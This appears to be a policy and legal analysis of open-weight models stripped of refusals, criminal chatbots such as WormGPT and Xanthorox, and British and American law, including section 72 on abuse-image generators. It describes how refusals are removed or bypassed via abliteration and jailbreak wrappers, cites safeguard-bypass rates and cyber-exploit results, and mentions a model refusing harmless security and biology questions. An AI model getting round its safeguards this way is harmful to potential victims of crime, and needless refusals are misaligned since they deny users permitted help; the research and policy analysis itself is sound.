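People who distribute models with their refusals removed often claim that nothing else has changed. This is roughly true of the models' capabilities. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained a version of it to comply with unsafe requests. That version refused almost none of them, and its scores on tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, did not fall much.

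The claim is less accurate about disposition. Fafuła took one model from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family and compared each with an abliterated version by the same maker. All four received identical briefings on 60 Polish companies and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall, making 21,600 predictions in total. The ordinary models never refused this task, yet the abliterated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both abliterated models used fewer words expressing uncertainty when criticising their own predictions. But the edit made Gemma state slightly less confidence and Qwen considerably more, so a maker can't easily tell in advance how a model will shift.

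These results cover only two pairs of models, and the study shows that such comparisons are easy to get wrong. In an earlier pilot, abliteration appeared to remove a model's self-doubt, but the difference arose mainly because the two versions had been compressed by different methods. Fafuła discarded another run because the abliterated model came with an outdated template that garbled its instructions. A prosecutor who had to prove what an edit did to a model would need an expert careful enough to catch errors like these.

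Stripped models also vary in how much they still refuse. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a stripped GLM-5.3 whose maker says it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. Anthropic's researchers found that after they removed GLM-5.3's restrictions, it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. But when Sokhansanj tested uncensored models from Hugging Face in 2025, they complied with only 74.1% of unsafe requests. A law against removing a model's refusals would therefore have to specify how much removal it prohibits.

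### How many there are

Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, against about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 in July, including models labelled "uncensored" or "heretic". By 23 September, Guézennec (2026), in *IA sans censure (abliterated)*, found 8,159, counting only models with the word "abliterated".

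These figures count uploads, many of which are copies of the same model. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), a study by the threat-intelligence firm 10a Labs, counted originals and copies separately. For the period from January 2024 to early March 2026, it found 3,471 original stripped models and 8,164 compressed copies, which other people had mostly made so that the models would run on ordinary computers. Three accounts produced 52% of the copies. The originals came from at least 1,055 accounts, most of which had published only one. Together, these accounts produced about 89 originals a month before Heretic and about 338 a month afterwards.

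The results also depend on the search terms. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) collected 17,104 models by searching for words like "uncensored" and "lewd" and for the names of mainstream models, which inevitably brings in some whose refusals nobody has removed. Garcia and colleagues discarded 30% of their search results as false positives.

None of these numbers measures danger very well. About 41% of the uploads that Garcia and colleagues found have between 3 and 8 billion weights. Models of that size can run on a laptop and are far less capable than the leading models. A thousand of them may add less risk than one copy of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed.

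### Who uses them

Developers can't see how people use models on their own machines, so the evidence about users is indirect. Heretic's creator reports 13 million downloads of models made with the tool, according to Akerman. The number of users is probably far smaller, since one person may download dozens of models and automated systems download them too.

Garcia and colleagues looked at 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend a model with its refusals removed. General chatbots made up 37%, and security tools and document-processing programs 16% each. The researchers classed a quarter of the programs as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking or fraud, and the rest as ambiguous. They used an AI model to sort the programs and didn't check its accuracy against human judgement.

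The one-quarter figure counts only public programs, so it leaves out careful fraudsters and people who chat with a stripped model at home, who wouldn't publish code. Garcia and colleagues also treat the missing safeguards as a deliberate choice by every developer, which seems too strong. Dolphin, a family of stripped models, powers 30% of the programs, largely because Ollama, a popular tool for running models locally, makes it available with one command. Somebody who wanted a program to summarise documents may have picked Dolphin because it was easy to install.

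The other evidence is mostly anecdotal. WYSU reports that several people on X said they had used abliterated models to make pornography, and that a user of a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to someone who wanted help with scam calls. A person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. These cases show that some people with bad intentions know about stripped models, but not how many.

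### A company named after the technique

Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, resembles the firm in case D. In September 2026 it launched a version of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed, which it advertised for attacking computer systems and testing AI agents. According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, it seems aimed at developers annoyed by excessive refusals. Many customers had complained that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless questions about security and biology.

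A spokesperson for the company told Gizmodo that its models still won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm, and that they can't produce images or video. So a seller can remove most refusals and keep a few, and a law needn't treat every stripped model as one that will answer any request.

Customers set most of the other limits. The company's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, advertises a filter that can allow, refuse, rewrite, redact or escalate each request according to the customer's rules. In one example, the filter lets a security team request attack code but blocks another user's question about how to harass a colleague. This helps an employer control its staff, but it does little to protect the public from the employer, since a criminal customer would choose permissive rules. The company also advertises that it retains no data by default,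 which suits clients with confidential work but would leave investigators with less evidence.

Selling access over the internet has one clear advantage over posting the weights, because the company can close a customer's account. But the customer might easily find another provider. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* offers stripped versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek models from several providers through a single connection and switches between them automatically.

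Commercial work also doesn't always stay with the company that paid for it. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, paid Dolphin's creator to make a model with its refusals removed. Garcia and colleagues found 73 repackaged copies of that model on Hugging Face, so what began as case D became case C.

Critics object to Abliteration's entire business. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that American companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. The company's customers could fairly answer that they need a model for lawful work that other models refuse, though the strength of that answer depends on the work.

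### The lawful uses

The best-documented use of these models is testing what a model could do if misused. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that assessing the worst case for an open-weight model requires analysing its harms under malicious fine-tuning. Someone therefore has to make a malicious version, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. OpenAI did not release that version, so testing is a strong reason to permit removing a model's refusals but a poor reason to permit publishing the result.

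There is also a good case for using these models in security testing. Testers often have to write a working attack to prove that a weakness is real, and a model that refuses is little help. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) recount in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic gave trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is strong evidence that capable models help defenders, but weaker evidence for publishing models with their refusals removed, since Anthropic chose who got access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using their most capable models for this work. Small firms may find it harder to get approved than large ones, which would be a real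 drawback of relying on registration.

Moderators need examples of abuse to train the software that detects it, and ordinary models may refuse to write them. Abliteration sells its model for this purpose, among others, and Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told NPR that models without safeguards can help catch bad actors. Samuel Hunter, a counter-terrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, suggested that police might use such a model to simulate attacks. These uses are plausible, but the evidence is mainly the word of people who work in the field, and one of the sources is selling a product. Guézennec offers a more modest classroom example, putting the same question to Claude and a Dolphin model to show students what alignment changes.

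There is evidence of demand for these models in fiction. Garcia and colleagues found 92 programs for sexual role-play or storytelling, most of them small personal projects. Much of that writing is lawful, and a novelist with a violent plot might also want a model that doesn't object to it. The evidence of demand is weakest for medicine. Complaints about Fable 5 suggest that people run into needless refusals on biology, but none of the categories Garcia and colleagues name is medical. Abliteration's home page shows a doctor asking about a smoker's chest pain, but an ordinary model would very likely answer that question.

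Resistance to censorship is a reason based more on principle, and it is the one Weidmann cares about most. He told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful "will lock in power structures forever". This argument is strongest where a developer has trained a model to avoid subjects that a government dislikes. Chinese models account for 38% of the stripped models and copies that Garcia and colleagues found, but they think makers chose Alibaba's Qwen mainly because it is widely used, so the figure is weak evidence that people are undoing state censorship. Weidmann's argument doesn't require a model that explains how to spread a poison, but Heretic isn't designed to separate refusals of that kind from refusals to discuss politically censored subjects.

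### A test with terrorist requests

In a pilot published in July 2026, the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them on 27 models, 23 of which had open weights. Its graders assessed nearly 2,500 responses. Two of the models were stripped versions that anyone could download. The organisation included them as a worst case and compared them with their ordinary counterparts.

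The models with their refusals removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The full set of models refused outright only 57% of the time, and in another 15% of responses they warned of the danger but still supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave real help towards making a weapon or planning an attack.

The testers also varied the reason they gave for each request. The models complied 17% of the time when the testers stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the time when they claimed to be doing research, although the technical content was the same. So a terrorist who is willing to lie can already get a good deal of help from ordinary models.

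Two stripped models are too few to support a general estimate. The testers also asked each question only once, in text, and never tried again after a refusal. Tech Against Terrorism therefore treats its figures as minimums, which is reasonable for the ordinary models. But a model that already complies with everything can't comply more often, so more persistent questioning would probably have narrowed the gap between the stripped and ordinary models. The figures also don't measure competence, since a small stripped model may agree to help and then get the chemistry wrong.

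### How much danger stripping adds

Weidmann compares an AI model to a search engine, and people who share his view often add that a model with its refusals removed reveals only what a determined person could find anyway. Tech Against Terrorism tested this by having an AI agent search the web for each request and collect what a competent person could find in a similar time. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what the search found.

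That counts against the comparison with a search engine. But only two of the models had their refusals removed, so at least 13 ordinary models must have done the same. The better version of Weidmann's argument is that other AI models already provide the help.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the most thorough test of an open-weight model with its refusals removed. Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, who couldn't build such a model from scratch but could train it further. They removed the model's refusals, then trained it to solve biology problems and use a web browser.

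Removing the refusals mattered a great deal on one test, which asked for long answers on biological threats. The published model scored zero because it refused, while the maliciously tuned one beat the experts. The tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of the four main biology tests and lower on the rest. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the extra training. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the tuned model didn't reach OpenAI's "High" risk level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI then published gpt-oss.

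OpenAI was judging its own product, but Wallace and colleagues probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available, because they didn't give the rival models the same malicious training. A deeper problem is that the test compares a new model with existing ones. If each developer publishes a model slightly more dangerous than the last release, every model passes and the total danger keeps growing. The study is also from August 2025, and open-weight models have improved a lot since then.

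The improvement is clearest in computer attacks. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, tested how well GLM-5.3 could build exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. Vonk reports that it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on known flaws in Chrome's code, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a second, harder test, GLM-5.3 completed 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.3's predecessor completed none. One researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

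Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it has some commercial interest in this conclusion. But Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's testers at AISI, found that recent open models perform like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

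The argument that information is available elsewhere doesn't really apply to a model like this. An attacker who knows what an exploit is still has to write one, which can take a skilled person a long time. Unlike a search engine, GLM-5.3 writes the exploit for the attacker.

However, most of this danger comes from publishing GLM-5.3 itself. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time without stripping it, and CAISI found that its predecessor's safeguards allowed that model to help develop exploits. Stripping such a model saves an attacker some trouble and makes the model more reliable over a long task, where a single refusal might stop the work. Stripping adds more danger when the developer has trained the model to refuse firmly, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A law aimed only at people who strip models would therefore reduce the danger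 least for models with the weakest safeguards.

*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the model's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time. An attacker who runs a model privately also leaves no record with its developer, so investigators may never learn which model wrote a piece of malicious code.

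Abliterated models may also encourage violence, but this harm has hardly been measured. Hunter told NPR that he was less worried about the information these models provide than about the way some of them cheerfully praise a plan to build a bomb, which might push an isolated person further towards violence. Ordinary chatbots have also encouraged people to do terrible things, so only a direct comparison would show how much worse the abliterated ones are.

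The hobbyist's upload in case C gives a skilled criminal little, because he could simply run Heretic at home. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can do this but thinks offering stripped models to everybody is different. The upload matters most to people who would never have bothered to make a stripped model, or who lack the computing power to strip a very large one. That is a fairly weak reason to punish someone for uploading a small model that can be stripped in ten minutes on a laptop. It is a stronger reason when the model is something like GLM-5.3, because the upload saves every later user about $1,200 and a good deal of skilled work.

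## Models built or sold for crime

The seller in case E advertises a model for a specific crime, while the hobbyist and the firm in cases C and D offer one that will help with anything. Products advertised like the one in case E have been on sale since 2023, and researchers who examined them found that most ran on a model someone else had built. An earlier model belongs in the same group, although its maker did not sell it and called it a joke.

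### GPT-4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning engineer with a YouTube channel, fine-tuned an open-weight model called GPT-J on about 134.5 million posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* calls the board notorious for racist and hateful content. Kilcher then had bots use the model to post on the same board. They wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days, according to The Gradient, and confused many users until the number of posts revealed that they were bots. He also put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to download, but did not release the bots' code.

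AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* reports that hundreds of researchers and developers condemned the project, which Kilcher called a "prank and light-hearted trolling". The AI safety researcher Lauren Oakden-Rayner made the most careful objection. In a press report kept by the AI Incident Database, she says there is nothing wrong with making such a model and testing how it behaves, and that her main concern is that anyone can use it. Her objection would apply to case B but not to case A.

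Hugging Face at first kept the model up. *The worst AI ever* reports that the company relied on Kilcher's warnings and switched off the feature that let visitors try the model on the site. Hugging Face soon blocked downloads, but people had already downloaded the model more than 1,000 times (Fortune, 2022).

In the Hugging Face discussion of *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*, Kilcher challenged Oakden-Rayner to name one concrete harm that his model made possible and GPT-J or a list of swear words did not. Nobody seems to have traced a particular harm to the downloads, so he had the stronger argument on that point. But his challenge didn't address his own use of the model to post thousands of abusive messages to people who hadn't agreed to take part. It is hard to judge how much those messages hurt anyone on a board where, as he said, his bots were among the milder contributors.

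### WormGPT

A year later, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer used GPT-J to build WormGPT, a chatbot he sold on HackForums, a site with a busy trade in cybercrime tools. He had previously sold data-stealing software, and he advertised WormGPT as a tool that "lets you do all sorts of illegal stuff". He told Krebs on Security (2023) that roughly 200 customers had paid for it.

When customers tried to use WormGPT to write ransomware and phishing emails, its developer began blocking some subjects and said he wanted people to see it as "uncensored" and not as a criminal tool. In the same weeks, he assured a forum user that it would write malware most antivirus programs would miss.

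Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, traced a modest $28,325 paid to two of WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023. Simonovich (2025), in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, writes that the service shut down on 8 August, the day Krebs on Security identified its maker. If both are right, some customers paid after the service had shut down.

WormGPT may really have been fine-tuned for crime, but most of the evidence comes from its maker. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, he claimed to have trained it on malware-related data. He also told Krebs on Security that it had "no difference from any other uncensored AI". WormGPT was reportedly built on GPT-J, a 2021 model that its developers had never trained to refuse requests, so a law against removing a model's safeguards would not have covered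 the best-known criminal model.

### What researchers found inside the successors

A seller can make a criminal chatbot more cheaply by adding hidden instructions to a mainstream model than by fine-tuning one. The instructions, called a jailbreak, tell the model to ignore its rules. The seller gives the product a sinister name and a new logo, which are all the customer sees. Security researchers call such a product a wrapper.

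In 2023, Lin and colleagues found 14 commercial services of this general kind, along with 198 free ones on public chatbot sites. They obtained nine of the commercial services and identified the underlying model in seven. Six of those ran on OpenAI's models, and only one, FreedomGPT, used an open-weight model with its refusals removed. When OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024, three of the services stopped working.

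Later services have been harder to identify. Simonovich got access to two chatbots that unrelated sellers both called WormGPT, and Unit 42 examined another WormGPT, which it calls WormGPT 4. *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, by Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo, describes tests of a service whose seller claimed to have built everything himself. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) describes MessiahGPT, and *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports what the security company Sophos learned about Luciferus.

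| Service | How the seller presents it | What researchers concluded |
|---|---|---|
| "WormGPT" from the seller keanu | Uncensored chatbot | xAI's Grok with a jailbreak |
| "WormGPT" from the seller xzin0vich | Uncensored chatbot | Mistral's open-weight Mixtral with a jailbreak, probably fine-tuned too |
| Xanthorox | Self-built model on the seller's own servers, $300 a month | Google's Gemini, at least in part |
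| WormGPT 4 | AI "without boundaries", $50 a month | Unknown, since the makers won't say |
| MessiahGPT | Trained from scratch with no ethical limits, from $8 a month | Claim unverifiable |
| Luciferus | Proprietary model with 120 billion weights, from $35 a month | Possibly Alibaba's open-weight Qwen |

Sancho and colleagues wondered why Xanthorox's developer would need to jailbreak his own model. When they asked the chatbot what it was, it repeatedly named Gemini, and Google confirmed that Xanthorox had been accessing its models against its rules. The fine-tuning they could detect removed restrictions and gave the chatbot a flirtatious personality, but they found no sign that it added criminal knowledge.

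Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that most products across the market are wrappers, altered open-weight models or old services under new names, and that the current WormGPTs share no code with the original. So case E, in which the seller actually tunes a model, is probably less common than sellers claim. An offence of making a harmfully disposed model would not cover a plain wrapper, because nobody has changed the model.

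The difference also affects whether a provider can stop these tools. Google can close Xanthorox's account, but Trellix describes APEX AI as attack-planning software that buyers run on their own machines, so no provider can cut it off that way.

These services were not very good in 2023. Lin and colleagues tested 22 attack programs that the services had written for two known security flaws, and none of them worked. In a survey, people spotted 78% of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before ChatGPT. Such services have done better in more recent tests. Sancho and colleagues thought Xanthorox's malicious code was effective and easy to follow, and Unit 42 got a working script for encrypting a victim's files from WormGPT 4. The sellers probably contributed little to this improvement, since a wrapper gets better whenever the model underneath does.

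Criminals also have other options. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found that talk of "Dark AI" products had declined since early 2024 and had largely been replaced by talk of jailbreaking mainstream models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found criminals sharing scripts for building cheap substitutes for the paid services. Rapid7 and Trellix describe a trade in stolen accounts for ordinary AI models. Shutting down every seller like the one in E would therefore mostly affect beginners who want something that works immediately.

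### Ordinary crimes that already cover the seller

Criminal law already has ways to deal with people who supply criminals. How well these work against the seller in E depends on the country and on how much the seller knew about the buyers.

Under American federal law, someone who aids and abets a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. If a buyer uses a model to write emails that cheat a pensioner out of her savings, a prosecutor who charges the seller must prove that the fraud happened, that the seller helped with it and that the seller meant it to succeed. This is fairly easy if the seller coached the buyer on the wording, but much harder if the seller took a cryptocurrency payment from an anonymous account and never heard from the buyer again. The prosecutor then has to find a buyer, link a fraud to the model and persuade a jury that the seller intended that particular fraud,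 not just that the seller wanted customers to commit fraud in general.

The Supreme Court discussed that last step in 2025, when it rejected Mexico's lawsuit against American gun manufacturers. The Court accepted that a person can aid a whole category of crimes without being tied to a particular crime, but only if their participation is pervasive and systematic. The gunmakers sold a lawful product through ordinary dealers. A seller who designs a model for fraud and advertises it only to fraudsters is in a much weaker position, although no court seems to have applied the test to such a seller.

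Conspiracy is a useful charge for prosecutors because the fraud need not succeed, but it requires an agreement to commit a crime, and selling something to a criminal is not the same as agreeing to join in. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court held that people who supplied sugar and yeast to illegal distillers had not joined the distillers' conspiracy, because the government had not proved they knew of it. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld the conviction of a drug company that kept selling a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could need. A jury could infer that the company shared the doctor's purpose because morphine was a restricted drug and the sales went on for years.

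A model tuned for fraud is more like the morphine than the sugar, because it has few innocent uses. But a single anonymous sale is not much like the company's long relationship with the doctor. A seller who runs the model on his own servers, renews subscriptions and answers customers' questions gives a prosecutor more evidence than one who sends a file and has no further contact with the buyer. Prosecutors have won convictions against suppliers of other services on similar grounds. Krebs on Security's *A Little Sunshine* reports that four men accused of providing web hosting to cybercrime groups pleaded guilty to conspiracy and racketeering.

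Fraud is an awkward charge against the seller, who usually takes no part in deceiving the people his customers target. But he may be deceiving the customers themselves. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT and never received access to any of them. Taking money for something one doesn't intend to deliver is fraud even if the buyer is a criminal, and passing off Gemini as one's own model might be fraud too. These cases would be difficult to pursue because the cheated customers are unlikely to go to the police.

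### Sellers who know no particular buyer or crime

English law deals with this problem more directly. Under the Fraud Act 2006, it is an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply an article knowing that it is designed or adapted for use in fraud, or intending it to be used for fraud. An article can be a program or data in electronic form, which seems to include a model's weights. Making the model or offering it for sale with that knowledge or intent is enough, so the prosecutor doesn't need a victim or even a buyer. If the seller in E were within reach of an English court, the advertisement could supply most of the evidence. The offence might also cover a wrapper, because the hidden instructions are data and the seller has adapted them for fraud.

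The Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it an offence to do something capable of assisting several kinds of crime, believing that at least one of them will be committed but not knowing which. A person can be guilty even if none of those crimes is committed. In 2013 the Court of Appeal upheld Omar Sadique's conviction under this provision. His business had supplied drug dealers with chemicals for diluting their drugs.

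This offence could conceivably extend to the hobbyist in C. The prosecutor would have to prove that the hobbyist believed someone *would* commit crimes with the stripped model, and suspecting that someone might is not enough. The Act also gives a defence to people who acted reasonably, and a jury might well accept that defence from someone who had posted a general-purpose model.

American federal law has no general equivalent. New York's offence of criminal facilitation requires only that a person believe they are probably helping somebody who intends a crime, but the person helped must then commit a felony. The gap in E is therefore mainly American, and it is widest when the seller has made and advertised a model but the police can't find a buyer who used it. Prosecutors have convicted malware authors under laws on hacking tools, and those laws may fill part of the gap if the model writes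 malware, but they are less useful against a model that writes romance scams.

Sellers can also try to avoid E with disclaimers. WormGPT's maker disclaimed responsibility for what customers did with it, and Xanthorox's terms of service forbid illicit activities. A jury can disregard a disclaimer that contradicts the rest of the advertisement. But a seller who is careful from the start and markets the same model to security testers looks like the firm in case D. The prosecutor would then need private messages or sales records to show what the seller intended.

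### Microsoft's lawsuit and the missing prosecutions

The best-known legal action against a group accused of selling harmful uses of AI is Microsoft's civil suit against the members of a network it calls Storm-2139, filed in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* names four defendants and accuses them of misusing the company's Azure OpenAI Service to produce sexual images, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. Microsoft's claims relied on laws against computer intrusion, racketeering and the circumvention of technical locks on copyrighted works. Early in the case the court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the network used. There seems to be no public report of a final judgment.

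None of those claims depends on anyone having made a harmful model. The models were OpenAI's, running on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft could sue because the defendants had allegedly used its service without permission. If the group had altered an open-weight image generator and run it on their own machines, Microsoft would have had few grounds to sue, even though the women in the images would still have been wronged.

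There also seems to be no public record of an arrest or conviction for making or selling a criminal language model. (Britain has created a separate offence for image generators made for child abuse.) Police have instead pursued people for what they did with ordinary models. For example, IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026) reports that a 15-year-old in Japan faced charges of business obstruction in July 2026 for allegedly using ChatGPT to develop software for an attack that deleted more than 46,000 accounts at an anime company.

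Existing law may cover the sellers, but enforcing it is difficult. WormGPT's maker gave an interview to a crime reporter, but most of the others hide behind invented names, take cryptocurrency and may live in countries that won't extradite them. The sums are also small, and a prosecutor with limited time may reasonably prefer to pursue a ransomware gang. A new offence of making harmful models would let prosecutors bring a case without finding a buyer, but the police would still have to find the seller.

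## Britain's offence of making a child sexual abuse image-generator

The British Parliament has already made it a crime to create one kind of harmfully disposed model. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers image generators made or adapted to produce sexual images of children. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that anyone bought the model or that it ever produced an image.

### Why the government wanted the offence

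It was already illegal in Britain to make, possess or distribute sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones, but it was not illegal to possess a model built to make them. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026), offenders further train ordinary image models on large numbers of abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child. Some sell these models to other offenders at a considerable profit.

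In March 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and works to get them removed, found that offenders on dark web forums were widely sharing a guide to producing abuse images with a mainstream image generator. In May it found another guide, on training a model with one's own collection of abuse images, which victimises the children in those images again. The IWF also found an anonymous web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

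IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) counts 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, and IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports a 14% increase over the previous year. The factsheet counts 3,443 videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%, which implies that there were 13 in 2024. In the first half of 2026, IWF (2026) found more AI images than in all of 2025.

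Children are also reporting more faked images of themselves. Report Remove, a service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline, received 420 such reports in the first six months of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) adds that some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI.

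The government's November 2025 press release announcing new powers, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), led with reports of AI abuse material more than doubling, from 199 to 426. Its notes show that the number of images and videos fell over the same ten-month periods, from 6,459 to 5,560. Reports can rise while the number of images falls because the IWF counts a web page as one report however many images are on it. The share of material in the most severe category also rose, from 41% to 56%.

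None of these figures shows how many specially trained models exist, or how many of the images came from them rather than from ordinary models. The guides and the page of 128 victims are still good evidence that people make and share specially trained models.

The gap in the law was also narrower than it seems, because anyone who trains a model on abuse images must have the images, and possessing them was already a crime. The new offence matters more when someone has bought or downloaded a finished model, or has trained one on innocent photographs of a real child.

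### What section 72 forbids

Section 72 adds section 46A to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Section 46A makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for facilitating their creation. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing.

The word "adapt" covers fine-tuning, and probably also making a small adapter file to attach to someone else's model. The adapter can't produce a picture by itself, but it facilitates the creation of one.

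A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. The model's weights are information in electronic form, and a website that lets customers use the model without downloading it is a service. The definition seems wide enough to cover a wrapper too, as does the Fraud Act's definition of an article.

The offence concerns two kinds of image. The first is an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child, meaning an image that looks like a photograph, however it was made. The second is a "prohibited image" under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, a category that includes some drawings and cartoons. A model that produces only cartoons can therefore fall under the offence, even if the cartoons don't resemble any real child.

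Section 46A doesn't specify what a maker must have intended or known, so the courts will have to decide. English courts usually presume that Parliament meant a serious offence to require a guilty mind, and the words "for use for" suggest a purpose. A court would probably ask whether the defendant meant the model to be used to create these images.

The maximum sentence is five years in prison. An offender sentenced to at least 12 months must also keep the police informed of where they live, under the notification rules for sex offenders. If a company commits the offence, a director who consented to it or connived at it is guilty as well. The offence also applies to British nationals and companies acting abroad.

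Section 73 creates almost the same offence in Northern Ireland, and section 74 does so in Scotland. Both carry a maximum sentence of five years. The Scottish offence covers only photographs and pseudo-photographs, so someone who tuned a model to produce only cartoons of child abuse could be guilty in England but not under section 74 in Scotland.

### The defences

The defendant has to prove any of the defences, and which ones are available depends on what the defendant did.

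| Defence | Making or adapting | Possessing | Supplying or offering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acted for MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, as a member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acted for Ofcom's online safety work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Received it unasked and didn't keep it for an unreasonable time | No | Yes | No |
| Didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect | No | Yes | Yes |

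The defence for Ofcom, the regulator that enforces Britain's online safety rules, also covers outsiders who help it. Anyone, not only the police, can use the crime-prevention defence if they can prove that preventing crime was their purpose, and the crime can be anywhere in the world.

The last row is a good reason to think that "for use for" refers to the maker's purpose. Someone who makes a tool for a purpose knows what it is for, so a defence of ignorance would be pointless. But if a court judged the model by its features alone, someone who made one by accident would have no defence, while someone who unknowingly passed it on would have one.

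Internet companies get separate protection. A network that merely carries the file commits no offence. Nor does a site that stores it for a user, if the site didn't know what the file was when the user uploaded it and removes it promptly after finding out. This would protect a site such as Hugging Face without requiring it to search its collection. But the protection covers only storing and transmitting, so a site that also ran the model for visitors might not be protected.

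A complaint may also leave a host unsure of what it knows. If someone reports that a model can produce illegal images, the host learns what the model can do, but not necessarily what its maker adapted it for. A cautious host will delete the model anyway, since it loses little by doing so. The uploader of a lawful model may therefore lose it without a court ever considering what it was adapted for.

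### Researchers and authorised testers

None of these defences is a general defence for research. Section 76 of the same Act creates a Scottish offence of possessing written guidance on abusing children or creating abuse images. A person charged with that offence can offer a "legitimate reason" for having the document, a defence that isn't available to a person charged over an image generator.

A researcher could try the crime-prevention defence. It would be a reasonable argument for someone who trained a generator in order to build software that detects its output, and a weaker one for someone studying how image models combine what they have learned. Either researcher would have to make the argument as a defendant in a criminal trial, and few universities would allow a project that risked one.

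Ordinary safety testing had a similar problem even before the new offence. If a tester asked their company's model for an abuse image to check that it would refuse, and the model produced one, the tester had created an illegal image. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a speaker in the House of Lords acknowledging in November 2025 that testers could be prosecuted for this. Companies therefore couldn't lawfully check whether their own models would produce such images, even though criminals could find out.

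Section 111 lets the Secretary of State, a senior government minister, make regulations that give a defence to people the minister has authorised to test technology. Those people may investigate whether somebody has made or adapted a tool for creating prohibited material, or test whether a tool can be used to create it. Section 112 lists the offences that the defence can cover, including the one in section 46A and its Scottish and Northern Irish equivalents.

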